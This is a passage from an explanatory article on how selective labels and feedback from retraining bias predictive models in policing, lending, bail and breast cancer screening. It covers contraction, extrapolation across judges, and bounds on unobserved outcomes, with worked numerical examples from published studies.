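| 0.5 (patrols find more crime) | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| 1.2 (patrols find much more crime) | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 (patrols deter crime) | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | settles at 6.7 |

With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at 10/(1 − β) if β is between −1 and 1. If β is above 1, they grow without limit, and if it is below −1, they swing back and forth by growing amounts. Developers can stabilise a strong positive loop with regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. A penalty of δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so with a β of 1.2 and a δ of 1, the predictions settle at 12.5.

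Settling doesn't guarantee the right ranking. If β is 0.5 everywhere, districts with 10 and 11 reports settle at 20 and 22, which keeps them in proportion. But if officers find more in the first district, raising its β to 0.6, it settles at 25 and ranks above the second.

For more complex models, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard condition, ε < γ/L. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and L measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a shift in the data. There is no guarantee if the condition or its smoothness assumptions fail.

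Cut-offs are a common reason that retraining fails to settle on a stable model, because a tiny change in a score can reverse a decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that with a cut-off there may be no stable model. Suppose police patrol a district only if they expect more than 10 crimes, and patrols cut crime there from 12 to 6. If the model forecasts 12 crimes, police patrol and 6 occur. The model then forecasts 6, police stop patrolling, and crime returns to 12.

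Hardt's result also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. Lenders and employers often break this condition, because they see no outcomes for the people they turn away.

### Lending and hiring

A hiring model that learns from the performance of the people hired can correct its overestimates of applicants but preserve its underestimates. If the model overrates graduates of a certain college, the employer hires some, sees their work, and can lower the rating. If the model underrates them, the employer hires none and learns nothing more about them.

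*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second kind of mistake, in which every loan applicant would repay. The model uses one feature, x, which is −1 for 90 percent of applicants and 1 for the rest, and estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Training can set θ anywhere from 0 to a maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50 percent.

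If the lender could see all the outcomes, the best value would be θ = 0, which gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of repaying, so everyone gets a loan. Raising θ would improve the predictions for one applicant in ten and worsen them for the other nine. But suppose θ starts at 0.1. The model then gives applicants with x = −1 a 47.5 percent chance of repaying, and the lender refuses them. All the recorded outcomes come from applicants with x = 1, who all repay, so a higher θ always fits the records better. The first retraining therefore raises θ all the way to B. If B is 5, the model gives refused applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying and accepted ones 99.3 percent, which almost perfectly matches the lender's records.

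Nobody's behaviour changed in this example, so selection alone was enough to cause the error. The example is contrived, because the model has no constant term and so can't represent the fact that everyone repays. It proves that retraining on accepted cases can go this wrong, but not that it usually does.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending in which decisions changed applicants' credit scores. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced a final model further from the stable model than their own method did, and adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped. Their method trains against the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants. The range of plausible outcomes depends on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. A lender that uses a fixed cut-off can't learn this from its records of accepted applicants. In one experiment,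 they estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random.

The loop can also hide unfairness from a lender that is checking for it. One common standard, equality of opportunity, compares the share of creditworthy applicants who get loans in each group. Suppose a lender accepts 80 of 100 creditworthy applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The true gap is 40 percentage points. If the lender measures only accepted applicants, every creditworthy person in the data has a loan, so both groups score 100 percent and the measured gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the measured gap stays at zero however unfair the lender becomes.

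The same paper simulates a lender whose borrowers gain a point on their credit score when they repay and lose one when they default. Refused applicants keep their old scores, so they can't look better next time. Three methods meant to limit unfairness left true gaps of 30 to 41 points when given only accepted applicants' outcomes. A method that also estimated refused applicants' outcomes cut the gap to about 3 points. Its reward, which counts repaid loans against the cost of lending, was about 23 percent lower than that of the other three. But it was about 8 percent higher than the reward of a fairness method given every applicant's true outcome. This was because the new method accepted more people, including riskier ones, to keep the accepted and refused groups from becoming too different.

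## Evaluating a model by comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

A court considering a model for bail decisions will want to know whether it would choose better than the judges do. Comparing the model's failures with the judges' on past cases is difficult because the model would release some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The records can even be misleading. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants appear in court because they are in detention, so their appearance is no evidence that they would have come back on their own.

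Testing the model only on released defendants doesn't show whether it would improve the court's decisions either. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports an AUROC of 0.707 among released defendants for a model trained on New York City cases, and explains why this figure alone isn't enough. Suppose a court releases half its defendants. Even an excellent model can't improve on judges who already detain exactly the riskier half, while a poor model can improve on judges who decide by tossing a coin.

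However, outcomes are missing for only one kind of disagreement. When the model would detain someone whom a judge released, the outcome is recorded. Researchers can therefore work out what would have happened if a lenient judge had detained more people, without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this fact in a method called contraction, which shrinks the group of people whom the most lenient judge released:

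1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all the cases that judge heard.
2. Use the model to rank the defendants whom that judge released, from riskiest to safest.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share still released equals the release rate of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures among those who remain, and divide by all the cases the lenient judge heard.
5. Compare the result with the stricter judge's failures per case.

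Suppose the most lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. A stricter judge also hears 100 cases and releases 70 defendants, of whom 14 fail to appear. To match the stricter judge's release rate, the model would detain the 20 defendants it ranks riskiest among the 90 the lenient judge released. If 9 of those 20 failed to appear, 9 failures would remain, compared with the stricter judge's 14.

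Detaining 20 of the 90 at random would have prevented 4 failures on average, leaving 14. So the stricter judge in this example did no better than chance at choosing whom else to detain.

The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- The judges hear similar cases. Courts rarely draw lots, but the choice of judge often depends only on who is on duty. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment.
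- The judges differ in leniency, and the most lenient one has heard enough cases to give a reliable count.
- Judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge also arranges for reminders before each court date, the model will get the credit for the failures they prevent.
- The lenient judge is no better than the stricter one at using unrecorded information. The 10 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained throughout, even if the model would have released some of them. Contraction therefore tests the model together with that judge's detentions. If the judge noticed signs of flight that aren't in the data, the result will flatter the model.

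Contraction can't test release rates above 90 percent in this example. To reach 95 percent, the model would have to release 5 of the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained, and the data contain no outcomes for them. Adding more judges helps only if one of them is more lenient. Where the law bars release, even the most lenient judge has to detain people, so their outcomes are missing too.

### Which defendants New York's stricter judges detained

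Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a later check, trained a model on 443,751 and tested it on 110,938. Judges had released 73.6 percent of all defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear. They used failure to appear as the label because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

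The model's predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for the riskiest defendants. Among the 1 percent with the highest scores, the model predicted that 62.6 percent would fail to appear. Judges released 48.5 percent of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

The judges might still have known the risk and thought that only an even higher risk justified jail. If so, a stricter judge should first detain the riskiest of the people a more lenient judge would release. To check, the researchers divided judges into fifths by leniency, comparing only those who worked in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week.

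The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had detained people in order of predicted risk, all the extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third did. The rest were detentions of people with lower predicted risk, while many riskier defendants went free.

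The first two rows of the table compare the average for the four stricter fifths of judges with the most lenient fifth. The last two compare all the judges' decisions with a simulation in which the model decides every case.

| Comparison | Judges | Model | Needs imputed outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in failures when detention rises by 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | No |
| Rise in detention that cuts failures by 18.7% | 13.0 points | 6.3 points | No |
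| Failures per 100 defendants when 73.6% are released | 11.3 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Share detained when there are 11.3 failures per 100 | 26.4% | 15.4% | Yes |

The first two rows still depend on the lenient judges having no special skill at using unrecorded information. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released. If those judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risks, the model would have underestimated failures among people whom stricter judges released, but its predictions were about right. This isn't conclusive, because a lenient judge who detains a few people very skilfully could leave the same average risk among those released as a strict judge who detains many people less skilfully. They also compared each judge's more lenient periods with the same judge's stricter ones. After accounting for what was on file,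 the failure rate hardly changed, which suggests that unrecorded information did little to help judges separate risky defendants from safe ones.

### Gains that depend on imputed outcomes

The last two rows of the table give the study's best-known results: 24.7 percent fewer failures with the same number of people in jail, or about 42 percent fewer people in jail with the same number of failures. Both require the model to release people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed the missing outcomes for these people from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

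They acknowledge that the model will look too good if judges detained people because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. The bank had the same problem with the applicants it refused. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* tries five ways of filling in missing outcomes for models that predict failure to appear, and notes that all such methods depend on unverifiable assumptions.

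Two findings make the New York results more believable. Most of the improvement comes from detaining high-risk people whose outcomes are known because judges released them. Even when the researchers assumed that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear, the model achieved 58 percent of its original reduction in failures to appear and 44 percent of its original reduction in detention. The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the model, so the true effect would depend on whether they did.

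These gains are often described as reductions in crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also describes them this way, but notes that "crime" here mainly means failure to appear. In the same simulation, a model trained to predict failure to appear also reduced re-arrests, but by 11.1 percent.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) found a similar pattern when it compared statistical rules with judges who either released people without bail or set bail. The judges released 69 percent without bail, and 13 percent failed to appear. A rule based on a risk score would have released 84 percent, with an estimated failure rate of 14 percent. This result also relies on outcomes estimated by a model, but some judges in the study released more than 90 percent of defendants, so a contraction test at 84 percent might have been possible.

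### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge released everyone and heard the same mix of cases as the others, the failure rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the failure rate for such a "supremely lenient" judge by extending the trend in how failure rates change with release rates across real judges.

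Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of similar defendants, and 14, 15 and 16 percent of those released commit misconduct by missing a court date or being arrested again. A straight line through these points reaches 17 percent at a release rate of 100 percent, so 17 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. The most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and 14.4 of those 90 commit misconduct, which leaves 2.6 of the 17 among the 10 detained. The line provides the overall rate that the bank with 100 identical applicants lacked.

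Arnold and colleagues use these overall rates to measure discrimination. A simple comparison of release rates could be misleading if the groups differ in risk, so they compare Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential, Y*. Nobody knows Y* for a detained person, but the average for each group is enough:

P(D = 1 | Y* = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) / P(Y* = 1)

Here D = 1 means release. The court's records contain both terms in the numerator, and the extrapolation gives the denominator. The numbers below are invented.

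| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 80 | 74 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 12 | 14 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (extrapolated) | 20 | 25 |
| Release rate, people who would commit misconduct | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Release rate, people who would not | 68 of 80 (85%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |

The release rates of Black and White defendants differ by 6 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the difference in risk, but Black defendants are still 4 or 5 points less likely to be released than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

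In New York City, the actual gap was 6.8 points. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of it (62 percent) remained between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential. That gap was larger among stricter judges. Under a further model, which relies on stronger assumptions, it came partly from racial bias and partly from judges using race as a sign of risk.

Extrapolation corrects for selection but not for mismeasurement. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that differences in measured risk may result from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. If police are more likely to arrest a Black defendant than a White one for the same behaviour on release, the method will count some discrimination as a real difference in risk, and the estimate of 4.2 points will be too low.

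The same approach can correct a model as well as measure judges' decisions. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that an ordinary model for New York scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential, partly because the Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. The researchers estimated this kind of difference for each input, subtracted it, and trained a new model on the adjusted inputs, which removed the gap in scores. The new model's estimated mean squared error was also 12.1 percent lower, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. However, the adjustment explicitly uses race, and the researchers say its legal status is unclear.

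### When judges override an algorithm

Many courts already show judges a risk score and leave the decision to them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received both a score and a recommendation to release or detain. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

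An override might mean only that the judge wants to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For a judge who releases 80 percent, they need the misconduct rate among the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest scores. Judges detained some of these defendants, so the researchers estimate the rate by extrapolating across judges to a release rate of 100 percent within this group. They repeat this for a range of score cut-offs.

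At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. This result doesn't depend much on extrapolating beyond the most lenient judge. When the researchers stopped the line there and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse.

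Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this is less certain. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct, or about 13.2 per 100 defendants. The extrapolated rate if everyone were released is 14.7 per 100. The 17 people detained would then account for about 1.5 cases of misconduct, a rate of 9 percent, making them considerably safer than the people released. That is possible, but the 14.7 estimate has a standard error of 1.0. If the true figure were 16.7, two standard errors higher, the rate among detained people would be about 21 percent, and the judges would have done better than chance on average.

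The paper's remark that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate is based on the same figures. The rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9 to 14.7 percent, but the number of incidents per 100 defendants overall would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7.

The 10 percent who beat the algorithm probably weren't just lucky, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and political affiliations, but were less likely to be former police officers. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after learning that another defendant had been arrested for serious violence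 while on release.

Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to skill in prediction, but the better judges were also much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling. If these prevent misconduct, part of the judges' advantage comes from changing what defendants do rather than predicting it. That would violate the assumption that judges affect outcomes only by releasing or detaining defendants. A court would also struggle to let only the best judges override the algorithm, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones.

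### Do judges differ only in strictness?

Many studies that compare judges assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release. A more lenient judge would then release everyone a stricter judge releases. Researchers call this assumption monotonicity and commonly rely on it when they compare judges to estimate the effects of detention. The results from the mid-Atlantic city contradict it. Among judges there with the same release rate, misconduct rates were 6.6 percentage points higher near the top of the range than near the bottom.

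*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows how differences in accuracy can look like differences in strictness. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. One judge is wrong about 10 percent of these 30 and 10 percent of the other 70. A less accurate judge is wrong about 30 percent of each group.

| | Accurate judge | Inaccurate judge |
|---|---|---|
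| Detained, of 30 who would commit misconduct | 27 | 21 |
| Detained, of 70 who would not | 7 | 21 |
| Released in total | 66 | 58 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 3 | 9 |

The inaccurate judge detains more people and so looks stricter, but is less likely to detain someone who is dangerous. Mungan warns that when judges differ in this way, a study of detention's effects can even get their direction wrong.

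Contraction would also give a misleading result with these numbers. To match the inaccurate judge's release rate, a researcher removes 8 of the accurate judge's 66 released defendants. Even if the model picks those 8 at random, fewer than 3 cases of misconduct remain on average, compared with the inaccurate judge's 9. The useless model appears far better than the inaccurate judge because its result includes the accurate judge's detentions.

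Extrapolation does even worse here. The misconduct rate among released people is 15.5 percent at a release rate of 58 percent and 4.5 percent at a release rate of 66 percent. A line through these points reaches minus 42 percent at full release, but the true rate is 30 percent. This is an extreme case because there are only two judges and both are far from full release. The error shrinks if many judges release nearly everyone, as they did for most score cut-offs in the mid-Atlantic city.

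Mungan's result requires that the evidence be equally informative in both directions and that judges not lean strongly towards one decision before seeing it. Bail judges may well lean towards release, and if some lean much more strongly than others, the usual ordering can still hold. The evidence is mixed. Mungan cites a study in which radiologists who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, so radiologists differed in accuracy as well as caution. But in a study of judges who voted on the same cases in panels, only about 4 to 11 percent of cases may have violated the weaker, average version of monotonicity, and its author argued that the resulting bias would be small. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that judges would decide alone the same way they vote on a panel.

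Judges can also pay attention to different things. *Multi-Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* (Sithole, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of case. Released defendants commit misconduct in 15 percent of the safer type and 35 percent of the riskier type. One judge releases 55 percent of defendants in the safer type and 45 percent in the riskier type, while another releases 30 percent and 70 percent. Both release half of all defendants, so a single measure of leniency treats them as identical, but 24 percent of the first judge's released defendants commit misconduct, compared with 29 percent of the second's.

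Sithole tested whether judges' felony bail decisions in Miami-Dade County fit a single scale of leniency. The data were inconsistent with a single scale for Black defendants, but not for other defendants. A comparison between racial groups could therefore reflect differences in which cases the judges disagreed about, as well as in how they treated similar people. Sithole calls the evidence on the size of this effect directional rather than definitive.

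These criticisms don't apply equally to every method. Contraction doesn't require judges to rank defendants alike, but it does require people with the same recorded risk to turn out equally risky whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this in New York and found no evidence against it. Arnold and colleagues also don't assume monotonicity. They need only enough variation between judges to estimate the trend reliably, so differences in skill don't bias the result if they average out at each release rate. If more lenient judges are systematically more or less skilled, though, the trend will give the wrong overall risk. The error could also differ between Black and White defendants, which would distort the estimate of discrimination.

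## Bounding the outcomes that were never observed

An institution that can't compare lenient and strict decision-makers can still adjust its records for selection, or work out how far the missing outcomes could change its conclusions.

### Imputation and weighting

The two usual adjustments are imputation, which fills in each missing outcome from observed cases with the same record, and the inverse probability weighting described earlier. Ulichney and Coston use both to estimate how well a model performs. Let L be the model's error in a case, such as the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome. The average error over all cases, selected or not, is then

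E[L] = E[ E[L | X, D = 1] ] = E[ D × L / P(D = 1 | X) ]

The middle expression is imputation. For each record, it averages the error among selected cases and applies that average to everyone with that record. The expression on the right is weighting.

In the earlier example of 200 applicants with and without steady jobs, weighting turned 10 recorded defaults into an estimate of 35. Imputation gives the same total. It assigns a 5 percent default rate (4 of 80) to the 20 refused applicants with steady jobs and a 30 percent rate (6 of 20) to the 80 without. This adds 1 and 24 defaults to the 10 recorded. With thousands of kinds of applicants, analysts have to estimate these rates with models. Imputation fails if the model of outcomes is poor, and weighting fails if the model of decisions is poor or a few cases have very large weights.

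Neither method works if something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of handling rejected applicants, using data on small loans in Spain. They conclude that filling in rejected applicants' outcomes can improve a credit model only modestly. Correcting the model's evaluation helped more. The lender's estimated profit was 8 percent higher when it used the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept. The corrected evaluation draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant, using a probability from an earlier credit score, and averages the model's performance over many draws. If the earlier score missed something the loan officers knew, the drawn outcomes won't reflect it either.

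An older method called parcelling allows for such knowledge. The analyst sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and assigns those in each band a higher default rate than accepted applicants in the same band. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that this works only if the analyst guesses the increase correctly.

### A range instead of a guess

Bounding replaces the guess about unobserved outcomes with a range. The bank approved 60 of its 100 identical applicants, and 6 of those 60 defaulted, so only the outcomes of the 40 it refused are unknown.

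| Assumption about refused applicants | Defaults among the 40 | Default rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 40 | 6% to 46% |
| Same rate as approved applicants | 4 | 10% |
| One to three times the approved rate | 4 to 12 | 10% to 18% |
| One to five times the approved rate | 4 to 20 | 10% to 26% |

The true rate is 22 percent, because refused applicants were four times as likely to default. Assuming they were at most three times as likely gives a narrower range that excludes the true rate, and the bank could not detect the error from its file.

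Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They define δ(X) as the difference in risk between unselected and selected cases with the same record, so that

P(Y* = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × δ(X)

For the 100 applicants, this is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.22. The analyst chooses a minimum and a maximum δ for each value of X. Setting both to zero gives the ordinary adjustment, and allowing any possible value gives the range of 6 to 46 percent.

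The limits can come from a multiple of the observed rate, as in the table, from a comparison of lenient and strict decision-makers, or from a proxy that the bank sees for everyone, such as default on a credit card. Suppose that 14 of the 40 refused applicants defaulted on a card, and that card and loan outcomes differed for 10 percent of approved applicants. If the outcomes would also have differed for 10 percent of the refused, or 4 people, between 10 and 18 of the refused would have defaulted on the loan. The rate for all 100 applicants would then be between 16 and 24 percent. This range contains the true rate, but it depends on the card being as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones.

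Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds for most of the usual performance measures, including mean squared error, calibration, precision, true and false positive rates, and the whole ROC curve, from which analysts calculate AUROC. They also bound how much these measures differ between groups.

A missing outcome can affect both the numerator and the denominator of a rate such as the true positive rate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 300 loan applicants as risky. The bank approved 40 of the flagged applicants, and 8 defaulted. It approved 160 of the 200 unflagged applicants, and 8 defaulted. In the observed outcomes, the model flagged 8 of the 16 defaulters, or 50 percent. Assume that refused applicants would default at one to two times the rate of approved applicants in the same group. That adds 12 to 24 defaults among the 60 refused applicants who were flagged and 2 to 4 among the 40 who were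 not. The true positive rate is highest with 24 and 2, when the model flags 32 of 42 defaulters, and lowest with 12 and 4, when it flags 20 of 32. It therefore lies between 63 and 76 percent, which excludes the observed figure of 50 percent.

When an applicant's risk is known only as a range, Rambachan and colleagues propose choosing the decision whose worst case is better, which protects the lender only if the true risk lies within that range. If refusing an applicant costs the lender nothing, the lender compares the upper bound with the break-even risk. If wrongly refusing a good customer costs as much as a good loan earns, and avoiding a default is worth as much as a default costs, the lender compares the middle of the range instead. With a break-even risk of 15 percent, a lender of this second kind would refuse the 100 applicants under the cap of five times, where the middle is 18 percent,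 and approve them all under the cap of three times, where it is 14 percent.

### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. The bank funded about a third, and 2.0 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. An application counted as funded only if the bank approved it and the applicant took the loan, so selection also depended on applicants' decisions, such as whether to take a better offer from a competitor.

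They first compared an ordinary score, trained on funded loans, with a cautious one that estimates the upper bound on each applicant's risk. For the cautious score, they assumed that unfunded applicants were at most twice as likely to default as funded ones with the same record. If the bank funded the lowest-scoring third of applications, switching to the cautious score would change the decision on 10.1 percent of all applications.

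The order changes because the cautious score adds the most risk for applicants from groups the bank rarely funded. For example, one applicant has a 3 percent risk, based on funded loans, and comes from a group the bank funds 80 percent of the time. Allowing for double that risk in the other 20 percent raises the score to 3.6 percent. Another applicant has a 2.5 percent risk but comes from a group the bank funds 10 percent of the time, so the same allowance raises the score to 4.75 percent. This caution is reasonable if the bank had good grounds for its earlier refusals. If it didn't, the cautious score puts those applicants at a further disadvantage. The data can't show which score is more accurate for unfunded applicants.

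The ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.637 on the assumption that unrecorded factors didn't matter. Allowing unfunded applicants up to 1.5 times the risk widened this to a range of 0.575 to 0.705. The score still ranked applicants better than chance, but a lender couldn't tell whether it was barely useful or fairly good.

For income groups, the conclusion depends on the measure. The score's error was 0.169 for funded applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. This gap could vanish only if some unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same record. Rambachan and colleagues call such a value the breakdown level. They label the two errors as mean squared errors, but the figures are probably square roots of those, because predicting 2 percent for everyone would give a mean squared error of only about 0.02. If 3 percent of lower-income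 and 2 percent of higher-income borrowers defaulted, a score that gave everyone their group's average risk would have mean squared errors close to the squares of the reported figures. The gap may therefore mostly reflect more defaults among lower-income borrowers rather than a less informative score. The AUROCs support this reading, since the lower-income group's was slightly higher (0.616, against 0.603 for the higher-income group).

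### Choosing the cap

A cap must specify which quantity it limits as well as how large the limit is. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) caps the odds of the outcome instead of its rate. Among the 100 applicants, the odds of default are 1 to 9 for those approved and 2 to 3 for those refused, so the odds differ by a factor of six and the rates by a factor of four. A cap of five times the rate therefore gives a range that includes the true overall default rate. If the odds can differ by a factor of up to five in either direction, the range is about 7 to 20 percent, which excludes the true rate.

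Recorded factors can help an analyst judge how strong a hidden factor could plausibly be. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) describes a way to measure how much an important recorded feature adds to predictions of the outcome and of selection. The analyst then asks whether a hidden factor would have to be much stronger than this feature to overturn the conclusion. In lending, the conclusion looks fairly safe if the hidden factor would have to matter more than an applicant's entire credit history. But this comparison is only a guide, since a loan officer could learn more from an interview than from anything in the file.

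Analysts who report the breakdown level don't have to choose one cap in advance. The breakdown level is how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and people who know the institution can argue about whether a difference that large is likely.

### Known prevalence and expert knowledge

Facts from outside the records can also narrow the range of possible answers. Balachandar and colleagues used two in their breast cancer study with UK Biobank data. The first, which they call the prevalence constraint, was the overall rate of 2 percent mentioned earlier. The second, the expertise constraint, was the assumption that some features, such as height, affect a woman's chance of a mammogram only through her risk of cancer. If height raises that risk and taller women have more mammograms, the size of the difference in mammograms indicates how strongly testing responds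 to risk. This helps the model separate risk from other reasons for testing.

The researchers didn't apply the expertise constraint to race, deprivation, genetic risk or age. Unequal access to care, unavailable genetic results and age-based screening could all affect testing among women with the same risk.

Among tested women, 6.0 percent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.8 percent of the fifth with the lowest. Some untested women returned for a visit after the ten-year study period, which allowed a partial check on the predictions for untested women. Their figures were 4.1 and 1.6 percent. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, about the same as for established models that use similar information. The researchers had deliberately withheld family history of breast cancer from the model, but such a history was about twice as common in the fifth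 of women with the highest estimates of hidden risk as in the fifth with the lowest.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model predicted that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so the younger women who had mammograms were probably at unusually high risk. The constraint kept the model from predicting a similar risk for young women who had no mammogram.

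The 2 percent figure may be wrong for these women. It implies that about 1 percent of the untested women had cancer, but only 0.05 percent had a recorded diagnosis. Some cancers may have gone undiagnosed, but published incidence figures also count only diagnosed cases, so the Biobank's volunteers may have had less cancer than the general population. The later diagnoses support the model's ranking of women who came back, but they don't establish the overall level of risk.

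### When the range is too wide

A lender that wants to keep defaults below 15 percent can do little with a range of 6 to 46 percent. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, concede that intervals without further assumptions tend to be uninformative. More records of the same kind won't help. Mansouri gives an example in which a quarter of cases have recorded outcomes, half of them positive. A model that always predicts "no" and one that always predicts "yes" are equally accurate on these records, however many there are. If every missing outcome is negative, the first model is wrong in 12.5 percent of all cases and the second in 87.5 percent. If every missing outcome is positive, the figures are reversed.

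Guerdan and colleagues reply that an institution often needs to know only which of two policies is better, in which case it can ignore much of the uncertainty. Here is an invented comparison between loan officers and a new rule.

| Officers' decision | New rule's decision | Applicants | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 48 | 3 |
| Approve | Refuse | 12 | 9 |
| Refuse | Approve | 4 | unknown |
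| Refuse | Refuse | 36 | unknown |

A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The officers made between 48 and 88 correct decisions, and the new rule would make between 54 and 94. Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, the rule would make between 2 and 10 more correct decisions than the officers. It gains 6 on the 12 people whom only the officers approved, and gains or loses at most 4 on the 4 people whom only the rule would approve. The 36 people whom both would refuse affect both totals equally, so they don't change the difference. Subtracting the two ranges ignores this and gives a wider range, from 34 decisions worse to 46 better.

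Guerdan and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They compared doctors who saw an algorithm's score with the algorithm alone, using the share of unselected patients who were correctly left out. Direct comparison favoured the doctors in every group except White patients under 65. Comparing separate ranges gave a conclusive result only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers still had to limit the influence of unrecorded factors, and they don't use the synthetic results to judge the real programme. The method also doesn't help with precision, which is calculated only from selected patients and so already excludes those neither policy selects.

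### Accuracy and fairness together

Regulators may need to know whether any alternative to a model would be fairer without being less accurate. Liu and colleagues study this question for two groups in their 2026 work on algorithmic frontiers. A model is on the frontier if no other model using the same information improves fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these three measures. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by statistical parity, the gap between the groups' rates of a given decision, such as approval.

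A lender can calculate the approval gap exactly because it doesn't depend on who would repay. If unrecorded information may have influenced who was approved, the lender can only bound each group's accuracy. Equality of opportunity would be harder to assess than the approval gap because it depends on who would repay.

An alternative can sometimes be more accurate than the current model whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues find such alternatives by assuming that every missing outcome agrees with the current model's decision, which is the worst case for any alternative. Suppose the model refuses a certain kind of applicant, but loan officers approved 70 of the last 100, and 60 of those repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone would be wrong 60 times and approving everyone 40 times. If these applicants are split evenly between two equally large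 groups, with the same outcomes in both, approving them makes decisions more accurate for both groups and leaves the approval gap unchanged. If the officers had approved only 40, all of whom repaid, we couldn't tell from the records whether approving everyone was more accurate, because the other 60 might all have defaulted.

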